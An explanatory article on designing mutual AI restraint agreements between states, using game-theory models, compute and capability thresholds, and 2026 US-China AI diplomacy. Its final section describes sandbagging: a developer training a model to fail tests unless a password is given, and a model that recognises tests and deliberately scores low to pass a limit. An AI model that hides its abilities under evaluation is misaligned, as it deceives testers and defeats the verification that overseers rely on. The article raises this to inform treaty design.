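# Mutual restraint agreements when violations cannot be observed or dated

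## Restraint agreements and three ways a violation can hide

A restraint agreement is a formal or tacit understanding in which each party forgoes an activity on condition that the others do too. States have made such agreements, mostly with rivals, about battleships, nuclear tests, biological weapons and missile defences. The classic account is *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin. It defines arms control as any "military cooperation between potential enemies" that makes war less likely, less violent if it comes, or cheaper to prepare for. Two governments that deeply distrust each other can still share an interest in avoiding a war or an arms race. They do not need a treaty, because one side can hold back and watch whether the other does the same.

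How well this works depends on what each side can see. An agreement has a *threshold*, a level of capability or activity that no one may exceed. The danger is often hard to measure, so negotiators may define the threshold by a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the danger. For artificial intelligence, an obvious proxy is *compute*, which means the chips and processing power used to train and run AI models, and the amount of calculation they do.

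*Monitoring* means collecting information about what a party does, by satellite photograph, inspection or espionage. *Verification* means judging from that information and other evidence whether the party complies. *Response* is what the other parties then do, such as protesting, imposing sanctions or resuming the forbidden work themselves. A government can have clear photographs of a building without knowing what goes on inside, or be certain of a breach without having a useful response. All parties see a *public signal*, but only one party sees a *private signal*, such as secret intelligence that it cannot show without exposing its source. Either kind can be a *false alarm*, a signal of violation when every party has complied.

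A ban on large underground nuclear tests is close to the easy case. Seismographs in many countries register an explosion within minutes, their records show its time and rough location, and few lawful activities produce a similar signal.

### The temptation to cheat and the ordinary remedy

A party may break an agreement even when the agreement serves it well. The standard model of why this happens is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose without seeing the other's choice. Here, players A and B each choose whether to comply or to race ahead with the forbidden activity. The table lists A's payoff first and B's second.

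| | B complies | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B complies, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by complying. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by complying. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, when they would each get 3 if both complied. The numbers are illustrative, and their order matters most. But 3 must also be more than the average of 4 and 0, because otherwise the two could do as well by taking turns cheating.

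The usual remedy is a threat to stop complying if the other party cheats. Game theorists call this a *trigger strategy*, in which a party complies until a signal of violation appears and then stops, either permanently or for a set time. It works only if the parties continue to interact. Suppose each round of the game lasts a year and the agreement has no fixed end. Two parties that both comply collect 30 each over the first ten years. If one party cheats from the start, and its rival finds out after a year and races from then on, the cheater collects 4 in the first year and 1 in each of the next nine. Its total is 13, less than half of what it would have collected by complying.

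The result depends strongly on the *detection lag*, the time between the start of a violation and its discovery. With a lag of five years, the cheat collects 25. With a lag of seven, it collects 31, enough to make cheating worthwhile over the decade. The faithful side gets nothing in each year it is deceived, so after a seven-year lag it ends the decade with 3, whereas racing from the start would have brought it 10. This calculation gives gains in every year equal weight and treats any discovery as conclusive. The problem is harder when play is repeated and the signals are doubtful.

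### Three kinds of hidden violation

The threat works best when a violation is recognisable, sudden and prompt to appear. Each of the cases below lacks one of these.

**The act is ambiguous.** A company may train a model to find software flaws so that it can repair them, but the same model can break into a rival's networks. Such work is *dual-use*, meaning that it serves both permitted and forbidden purposes. The other side may see all of it and still be unable to tell whether the condition for its threat has been met. If it stops complying on suspicion, it may punish an innocent party and destroy an agreement worth 3 a year to both. If it waits for certainty, a violator can continue for as long as the innocent explanation stays plausible. More monitoring does not necessarily help, since more photographs of the same data centre do not reveal the purpose of the work. Evidence of purpose would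 settle the matter, but it lies in internal documents and people's private intentions.

**The threshold is crossed gradually.** A laboratory hands its AI systems a little more of its research each month, until they do nearly all of it. It did not obviously break a promise not to automate research in any single month, so the other party has no clear moment to act. Punishing a small excess means giving up 3 a year for 1 a year, which is a bad trade. The party edging forward knows this, so the threat loses force at each step even though the steps add up. Good faith does not solve the problem, because two honest parties can disagree about whether one of them has crossed the threshold, and a developer may recognise only afterwards that its own system had passed it. A numerical limit, set in compute or in a score such as perplexity (how well a model predicts text), would give a sharper line, but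 only to the extent that the number is closely linked to the danger.

**The breach is discovered late, and nobody can date its start.** For example, inspectors might find a finished model on a hidden cluster of chips, with no record of when its training began. This is typical of a *covert programme*, forbidden work that a party to the agreement carries on in secret. Every violation has a *response window*, the period after it begins in which the other side can still respond effectively. If detection takes longer than that, the threat to respond is empty. In the extreme case, called *breakout*, the violator gains a decisive lead before the others can respond. Without a start date, the injured side also cannot estimate how much the violator gained, and so cannot judge how large a fair response would be. The violator can claim that the work predates the agreement, or that it began only in response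 to somebody else's breach, and the other side may be unable to refute either claim.

Real programmes can combine the three. A covert effort may grow gradually inside a lawful one, and the records discovered years later may be consistent with either a violation or lawful work.

### AI restraint in December 2026

As of early December 2026, neither the United States nor China, the two leading AI powers, has announced an agreed limit on AI development. People at AI companies have called for the means to create one, and the two governments have started talking.

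On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* listed among the signatories Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. By the next day there were 1,224 signatories, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. They wrote that leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that nobody can predict well how much this would speed up progress. They asked the US government to back international work on the technical means and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, but for tools to slow AI down if that ever becomes necessary, as Fortune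 (2026) described it.

Their reasoning closely follows the table above. They argue that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together do not exist yet. The Decoder, a technology news site, identified this as the key point of the text. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) made the comparison to a prisoner's dilemma in its headline. But the signatories are less united than their number suggests, and the personal comments some of them attached show real disagreement.

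In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must now slow the rate at which they improve their models, so that the work of preventing risks has time to keep up. Amodei expected progress to feel fast even so. A November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposed principles for AI legislation and described steps that Anthropic had voluntarily taken towards them. Such legislation can hold American companies to a common pace, but it does not by itself restrain a foreign rival, and restraining one is the harder part of the dilemma.

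Amodei addressed the foreign half before the UN Security Council on 23 September. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported a proposal that would start with small agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then add systems for governments to verify each other's commitments, and then a global alert system. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the same meeting that his company had slowed its development before and would do so again. His statement is in tension with the claim that nobody can slow down alone. Either a lone complier gets a payoff above the 0 in the table, at least for a while, or those slowdowns were too small to set OpenAI back much.

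Others at the Council doubted that such restraint would be mutual. Pakistan's representative warned against safety measures that serve to deny other countries technology. Clement Delangue, head of the open-model company Hugging Face, considered control of AI by a few companies and countries more dangerous than powerful AI itself. Roytburg noted that extensive testing and verification are also easiest for a few rich companies to afford. A country that expects an agreement to keep it in second place will not value joint compliance at 3.

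US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* called this the only concrete AI understanding between the two countries as of mid-2026, when it was written. The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of US administration. In May 2026 President Trump and Xi agreed to hold a new dialogue between the governments, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency.

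The two governments agreed on a form for the dialogue during Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each published its own account. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" for exchanging views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), describes the same two arrangements but adds that both sides agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", or SI. Xinhua's list uses "AI" and does not mention this agreement. The difference could matter to anyone drafting a limit, because superintelligence ordinarily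 means AI far beyond human ability. A rule about "SI" might cover no existing system if read that way, or every chatbot if "SI" is only a new name for AI.

The two leaders also described their aims differently. On the morning of their White House meeting, Trump posted that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Hours later, Roytburg reported, Xi spoke beside Trump about keeping AI always under human control. If Trump's post reflects a settled view, the United States may prefer a joint race to joint restraint, in which case the problem is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

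The incident channel is the most concrete product so far, but many of its details are unsettled. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would qualify. As late as 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not identify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. It could be valuable after an accident or for clearing up a false alarm, but it offers little against a covert programme, because the only party that knows of the violation has no reason to report it.

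US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described American hopes for the dialogue in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported plans for the alert channel and for sharing methods of testing models. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), also covering the speech, noted that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

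Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. Trump told NBC that the two thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", and that they "didn't get into the definition". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) applies the second remark to the word "minimum" in its main text but to superintelligence in its summary. No definition of either has been published since. On the same day, Trump said he opposed strong regulation meant to control or suppress superintelligence. In the Chinese government's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi urged closer communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The account does not mention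 guardrails.

It also does not mention an understanding on military AI that Bessent described the next day as a major achievement of the trip. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, Bessent gave the understanding two different scopes, saying that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that SI makes and that SI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Only the American side has described the understanding in public. It concerns the use of AI, so both countries would remain free to build whatever they like. It would also be hard to verify. An officer who weighs a strike for an hour and one who approves a machine's plan in two seconds are both "involved", and the two launches look the same from outside. The presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

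## Asking whether each side would comply unwatched

How much verification an agreement needs depends on what each party would do if nobody could check. A government that sees little use for what the agreement bans will probably comply anyway, which is part of why states gave up biological weapons. A government that would rather race than see both sides stop will cheat whenever it can. The dispute about AI is over where the United States and China fall between these extremes.

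### Three orders of payoff

The table gives A's payoff in three games, with B's payoffs the mirror image. The prisoner's dilemma has the same numbers as before.

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both comply | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| A races, B complies | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| A complies, B races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 | 3 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by racing, whatever B does. In a *stag hunt*, also known as a *trust dilemma*, A does best by complying if B complies and by racing if B races. Joint compliance and joint racing are both stable in a stag hunt, because neither side gains by changing its choice alone. In *deadlock*, both sides prefer racing together to complying together. The argument over which game fits is older than AI. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) notes that the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed rivalry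 between states as both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt in 1978.

Monitoring serves a different purpose in each game. In a prisoner's dilemma, it has to make punishment credible by exposing violations early enough that the cheat loses more than it gained. In a stag hunt, it only has to reassure each side that the other will comply. With the payoffs above, A should comply if it thinks B is at least 50% likely to comply. Suppose A puts that chance at 40%, and then an inspection finds no violation. If such inspections catch half of all violations and never raise a false alarm, A's confidence should rise to 57%, so it should comply. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the same result wouldn't change A's choice, since A would race even if it were certain that B would comply.

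Monitoring cannot make restraint attractive to a party in deadlock, even if it documents violations, so a designer has to change the payoffs or give up. Such a party may still sign, because it gets a payoff of 4 if it races in secret while the other side complies.

### The case for a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They borrow two assumptions from people who favour racing: that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed, rational and concerned above all with survival. They then argue that the same assumptions make racing self-defeating, for three reasons:

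- A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack the project before it is finished.
- A system that could defeat the strongest militaries would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it. It would probably have to improve very fast to give such an advantage, which leaves little time to develop controls.
- The few people in charge of the system could overpower their own country's institutions.

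Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs are 10 each for joint restraint, 1 each for joint racing, 2 for a lone racer and 0 for the state it leaves behind. With these payoffs, a state should comply if it thinks its rival has more than a one-in-nine chance of complying. They therefore think verification could be "far from perfect" and a treaty would need little enforcement.

This conclusion depends heavily on the 10. In a less reassuring example from the same paper, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not. If it regards the two outcomes as equally disastrous, it will build. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too. Agreements in a trust dilemma can therefore range from almost self-enforcing to workable only if each side is nearly certain that the other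 will comply.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, calculates the boundary between a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get 0. A lone racer wins a prize W with probability 1 − p and causes a catastrophe of size D with probability p. Racing alone is therefore better than restraint in expectation when (1 − p)W is greater than pD, so the boundary is p = W/(W + D). If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game becomes a stag hunt once the risk passes 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%.

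Just past the boundary, though, each side still needs a great deal of trust to comply. The next table sets W at 1 and D at 9. Like the post, it assumes that losing is as bad as winning is good, and that two racers have equal chances.

| Risk of catastrophe | Payoff from racing alone | Confidence in the rival needed to comply |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +0.5 | Even certainty is not enough |
| 11% | −0.1 | 90% |
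| 20% | −1.0 | 44% |
| 40% | −3.0 | 17% |

According to the post, fear of losing does not move the boundary between the games, but it does raise the confidence needed. If losing were five times as bad as winning is good, the confidence needed at a 20% risk would rise from 44% to 71%.

### What a decisive lead would change

The case against trust starts from the possibility that a violator could gain a lasting lead. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe a scenario they consider unacceptably dangerous, in which the US government races to build advanced AI and then takes unilateral control of AI development worldwide. For a violator, gaining such control would be breakout, which a trigger strategy cannot deter.

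*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, gives a formula for the temptation to cheat. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can replace human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Let A be the value of building it first and B the value of coming second. Let x be the chance that a state developing at the normal pace still beats a rival that accelerates, and c the loss that both suffer if either accelerates. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and a stag hunt when it is less than c. For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, the left side is 24. A shared loss of 10 then makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, while a loss of 40 makes it a stag hunt. A more durable lead widens the gap between A and B, which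 makes cheating more attractive.

Secrecy adds to the temptation to violate the agreement. Katzke and Futerman accept that a state could avoid provoking an attack by misleading its rivals about its progress, though they doubt that anyone could hide so large a project. But rivals by definition do not see an unwatched programme, so a preventive attack is much less likely. Leaders who expect to control the system may also see concentrated power at home as a benefit. The main remaining deterrent is the risk of losing control of the system, which a government confident in its engineers may put well below 10%.

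Nobody knows how decisive a lead in AI would be. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reviews the arguments. Some analysts fear that advanced AI could locate missile submarines or enable missile defences that stop every missile. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts, and others expect espionage to erase any lead. If the sceptics are right, restraint is easier because each side has less to gain from cheating and less to fear from the other's cheating.

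Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, bring these factors together in one model. Each state either pauses or races, and a win by a racing state carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The cost of catastrophe is measured against the value of a safe win. Take two equal rivals in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about what success requires. Their formulas then give three ranges:

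- If the cost is below about 1.6, racing is the only stable outcome.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9, the states face a trust dilemma.
- Above 8.9, each would pause even if the other raced.

If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, the lower boundary drops to about 0.8.

One state may also be far ahead of the other. Suppose the leader wins 88% of the time when both make the same choice, and the cost of catastrophe is 2. The leader then pauses and the laggard races, although equal rivals facing the same cost would be in a trust dilemma. An agreement that suits the leader may therefore need to monitor the laggard most closely. But in the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of risky technology races, a laggard that is only moderately hostile or not very capable avoids the risky technology unless it catches up.

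### When knowing a rival's progress helps

A state may know that its rival is racing without knowing how close the rival is to winning. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built an early model of this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team starts with some level of capability and decides how much speed to give up for safety. The team with the highest resulting score wins for certain. According to the summary in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), cutting safety improves a team's chances of winning but encourages the others to cut theirs. The model compares cases in which teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's.

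*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) generalises it. When two states know each other's capability and the better performer always wins, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by *enmity*, a measure of how much a state minds losing, up to a maximum of 1, where there is no risk of disaster. With enmity at 0.9, a leader that is 0.45 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.5, so its victory has a 50% chance of ending in disaster. With a lead of 0.9, it takes no risk.

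Armstrong and his co-authors concluded that, between bitter rivals, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to the model and find that this holds only when a small advantage in performance almost guarantees victory. In that case, rivals who learn that they are close cut safety sharply. When luck matters more, rivals gain less by cutting corners. Public knowledge is then safer, because rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less.

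Historical cases illustrate the argument. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted of Soviet factories turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed America was far behind. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Sputnik, by contrast, publicly revealed a close race in space, and Washington sped up its own satellite programme. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons without setting off a race with its rivals. These cases fit the model but don't test it, because the researchers chose them as illustrations.

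This is a reason for agreements to separate information about compliance from information about capability. A report that a rival is keeping to a limit can reassure the other side, but a detailed account of the rival's best system could prompt it to sprint if the two are close in capability. This is an inference from the model, which does not include an agreement.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. With more companies in the race, more of the industry's resources go into speed and the risk of disaster grows. Above a certain number, companies keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so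 it may as well try to win. A state that races hard may likewise want a race or only expect one, so its conduct alone does not distinguish deadlock from a trust dilemma. In the model, a company that credibly commits to going slower leads its competitors to slow down too. Companies can make such commitments under a government's laws, but states have no comparable authority above them.

### How people behaved in an experimental race

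Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people respond to such pressure. They recruited 338 people through the online platform Prolific and paired them as competing companies. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Two Safe players earned 1 point each, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Within a single round, these payoffs form a deadlock game.

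The race lasted at least five rounds, and each later round had a 20% chance of ending it. The player in front won 100 points, or the two split them in a tie. But a player who won or tied could lose everything through a setback. The risk of a setback grew with that player's share of Unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version. Over nine rounds, the average length, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 each in the 10% version, 27 in the 60% version and 7 in the 90% version. Two players therefore did better by both always choosing Unsafe only in the 10% version, and by only about two points each.

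The results supported neither of the preregistered hypotheses. Participants chose Unsafe about as often under a 60% maximum risk as under 90%, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The other findings come from exploratory analysis. The strongest is that participants were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. For a player who had just chosen Safe in a level race, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

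The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker. After both players had chosen Safe, players who were further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect was small and in the opposite direction.

We can infer little from the experiment about how a government would behave unwatched. Participants decided alone, endangered only their own earnings and had no agreement to break. They also saw every move their rival made. The results modestly support the idea that seeing a rival race makes people more likely to race, but they are not evidence about secret cheating.

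### Finding out which game the parties think they are in

Each government's beliefs about the payoffs matter more than the actual payoffs. American statements often sound like deadlock. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) notes that the White House called its 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race". Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but judge that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence. Technology companies have helped to shape the American view. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes them promoting the race with China in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. Any government that wants its rival to stop also has a reason to sound willing to stop itself.

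A designer could put these questions to each side, and to its rival's analysts:

- **Would it stop if it were certain that the other side had stopped?** If not, it is in a prisoner's dilemma or deadlock, and reassurance alone will not work.
- **Does it prefer a joint stop to a joint race?** If not, better monitoring will not help until something changes the payoffs.
- **How likely does it think catastrophe is, and how bad compared with losing?** Officials, generals and company heads may give different answers, so it matters whose view decides.
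- **What could it do with a secret lead, and for how long?** A lead that a rival could copy within months is much less tempting than one that could disarm it.
- **How sure must it be that the other side complies?** Inspections that would satisfy a government needing 11% confidence may be useless to one needing 90%.
- **Would its answers change if it fell behind, or after a change of leader?** An agreement that is safe between today's governments may not be safe between their successors.

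Each side can lie about whether it would comply unwatched, so actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence. A government that restricts its own companies before any treaty requires it, or opens its largest data centres to inspectors, gives up something a government planning to cheat would want to keep.

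## Drawing a line whose crossing can be recognised

Two governments have to agree on what counts as compliance, even if both would comply unwatched. If the threshold is vague, either can gradually move past it. Thomas Schelling called this *salami tactics* in *Arms and Influence* (1966), because it proceeds one thin slice at a time. His example was a child whose parents forbid going in the water. The child sits on the bank with both feet in, then stands up, then wades, and no single move seems worth a quarrel.

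### Ten small steps

Suppose A and B promise not to train AI models with "substantially more" computation than today's largest. A then uses 26% more for each new model than for the last, so the tenth takes ten times as much as the original. B loses 1 point of security with each step, or 10 in all. B can respond only by suspending the agreement for three years, during which it would get 1 point a year instead of 3 and so lose 6. If A made the whole increase at once, B would respond, since 6 is less than 10. But B loses only 1 point from any single step, so losing 6 to respond to that step isn't worthwhile.

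B could still respond early if it expected A to take the remaining steps. If a suspension undoes the latest step and prevents all later ones, then by suspending at the first step B would lose 6 but avoid losing 1 for certain, and 9 more if A meant to go on to the end. That is worthwhile if B thinks A is more than 56% likely to go on. The table repeats the calculation for later steps.

| Step | Computation compared with the original | Loss B could still prevent | Confidence B needs that A will go on |
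|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 times | 10 | 56% |
| 2 | 1.6 times | 9 | 63% |
| 3 | 2.0 times | 8 | 71% |
| 4 | 2.5 times | 7 | 83% |
| 5 | 3.2 times | 6 | Even certainty is not enough |

B probably grows more suspicious with each step, but it also has less left to protect. By the fifth step, B may be sure of what A is doing but have no reason to act.

Schelling described a remedy in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). People who must coordinate without talking tend to settle on whatever stands out to all of them. When he asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if nothing had been arranged, a majority chose Grand Central Station and nearly everyone chose noon. He called such an answer a *focal point*, and thought that limits in war work the same way. Both sides in the Second World War could understand "no gas" without discussing it, whereas a rule allowing some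 gas would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom.

A conspicuous line changes B's calculation. If both sides expect a response at the line, even a slight crossing is evidence of intent, and if B ignores it, both will expect no response next time. B then weighs what it would lose from a suspension against the loss of the whole limit, which is worth 10. Zero is usually the most conspicuous line, though governments can argue even about zero, as they have over very small nuclear tests. AI has no obvious equivalent, because nobody proposes to ban all of it and capability grows without a natural break. Both sides can at least easily name a round number such as 10²⁵ operations, but models do not change in any particular way at that threshold.

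### Four ways to write the rule

Negotiators can define the forbidden activity by its purpose, by a list, by a proxy or by a test of what a system can do. For AI, the clauses might look like this:

| Method | Possible clause | How a party gets round it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | No AI development aimed at military dominance | It claims a peaceful purpose |
| List | No use of the training methods in this annex | It invents a method that is not in the annex |
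| Proxy | No training run above 10²⁴ operations | It reaches the danger with a smaller run |
| Tested capability | No model that solves half of these hacking tasks | It makes the model score badly |

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, defines its ban by purpose, which lawyers call a *general-purpose criterion*. The treaty covers any germ or toxin whose kind or amount has "no justification" in peaceful work such as preventing disease. This wording never goes out of date, because it applies to agents that nobody has yet discovered. But the same vial can be lawful in a vaccine laboratory and unlawful in a weapons laboratory. Quantity helps a little to tell the two uses apart, since vaccine research needs grams of an agent, not tonnes. It helps less with AI, where one copy of a model can serve both lawful and unlawful purposes and further copies cost almost nothing.

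The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, combines a general-purpose criterion with three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains substances with almost no peaceful use, such as the nerve agent sarin. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both inks and mustard gas, and Schedule 3 includes phosgene, which the plastics industry uses in bulk. The lists determine what states must declare and where inspectors routinely go. Checking a chemical against them is quick, but they cover only known chemicals. After attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, member states took until November 2019 to agree to add such agents to Schedule 1, and the change took effect in June 2020. Novichok was illegal as a weapon throughout, because the general-purpose criterion also covers chemicals outside the lists.

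An AI agreement could copy this combination. A number or a list would settle routine cases, and a purpose clause would cover methods that the drafters did not foresee. The clause would be a weak basis for a severe response, since a suspected party can always deny having the prohibited purpose, but that party could no longer excuse its conduct by saying that the annex permits it.

### Leaving a margin

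Whichever method they choose, negotiators can set the line well below the level they fear. This *safety margin* allows for measurement errors and gives the parties time to argue about a suspicious case. It also keeps the line below the dangerous level for a while if that level falls. Suppose the limit is one hundredth of the computation that a dangerous model needs today, and better methods cut that requirement threefold every year. The margin then lasts log 100 ÷ log 3, or 4.2 years. If the requirement falls tenfold every year, the margin lasts two years.

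A wide margin forbids a lot of harmless and profitable work, so honest developers have reason to resent it. It also brings back a version of the salami problem, because a model slightly above a very low line does no damage, and a government that responds harshly to it will look unreasonable. The parties therefore have to agree beforehand that crossing the line is itself the offence, even if no harm follows.

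### Limits on training compute

Negotiators usually count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to prevent superintelligence, published a draft international agreement that would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any further training of an existing model above 10²³. Its verification system would track chips and require developers to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance. Outside estimates put the training of OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the ban would leave a wide margin by starting at about a twentieth of that.

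A fixed limit on training compute becomes less effective as better software lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calls this software efficiency. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that improvements in algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of overall progress.

On 4 December, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art. When Anthropic supported California's AI safety law, SB 53, it had treated 10²⁶ as a starting point for regulation. Since June it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. These thresholds determine which models are regulated and do not ban any,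 but a ban on training above 10²⁶ FLOP would have missed the same models.

On LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this really bad news for international agreements that depend on tracking compute. Some plans would let developers publish better algorithms on the assumption that inspectors watch every cluster large enough to exploit them. That assumption fails if small clusters are enough. Vladimir Nesov replied that McCandlish had spoken only of "most" models, so Anthropic's strongest systems may well have used more. The disclosure also undermines the Californian limit of 10²⁶ more than the MIRI limit of 10²⁴, which is a hundred times lower. But at the rates above, progress would erase that hundredfold margin in only a few years. The MIRI draft tries to slow this progress by also restricting research into better algorithms, but such research is much harder to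 see than a data centre.

A limit on training also does not cover the computation a developer uses to run the model afterwards. Many current models reason at length before they answer, and they tend to do better with more time. A model with 100 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, needs roughly 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP to produce each token, which is a word or part of a word. An answer of a thousand tokens therefore takes 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, and one that uses a million tokens of reasoning takes 2 × 10¹⁷. The longer answer may be far better, yet the developer could produce five million like it with the computation of a 10²⁴ FLOP training run. A rule that covered this computation would have to restrict how people use chips they lawfully own, which would be much more intrusive.

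### Limits on tested capability

Testing the finished model avoids these problems in principle, since what matters is what the model can do, not how its developer made it. But Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that AI capability, unlike temperature, has no scale on which one more point always means the same amount of change. A model that gains five points on a benchmark may have become slightly more dangerous or much more so, and negotiators who allow "small" increases in a score do not know how much added danger they are allowing.

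Tests can also measure a model's abilities only up to a certain level. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that Claude Mythos Preview could work on tasks for at least 16 hours. That was near the top of what METR could measure without writing new tasks. The tests available at that point could not have been used to enforce an agreement with a limit of 30 hours.

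The more basic difficulty is that a limit reverses developers' incentives. They normally want high scores, which are hard to fake, but under a limit they want low ones, which are easy to get by having the model do badly on purpose. A developer could train a model to fail certain tasks unless the request contains a password.

A model that recognises a test could also hold back without any instruction from its developer. Suppose it can solve 80% of a set of hacking tasks, but it recognises half of them as tests and solves only 10% of that half. It scores 45%, which is below a limit of 50%, so it passes. A tester who sees only the score cannot tell this model from a weaker one that is trying hard. Recognising a test lowers the score only if the model is also disposed to hide its ability.

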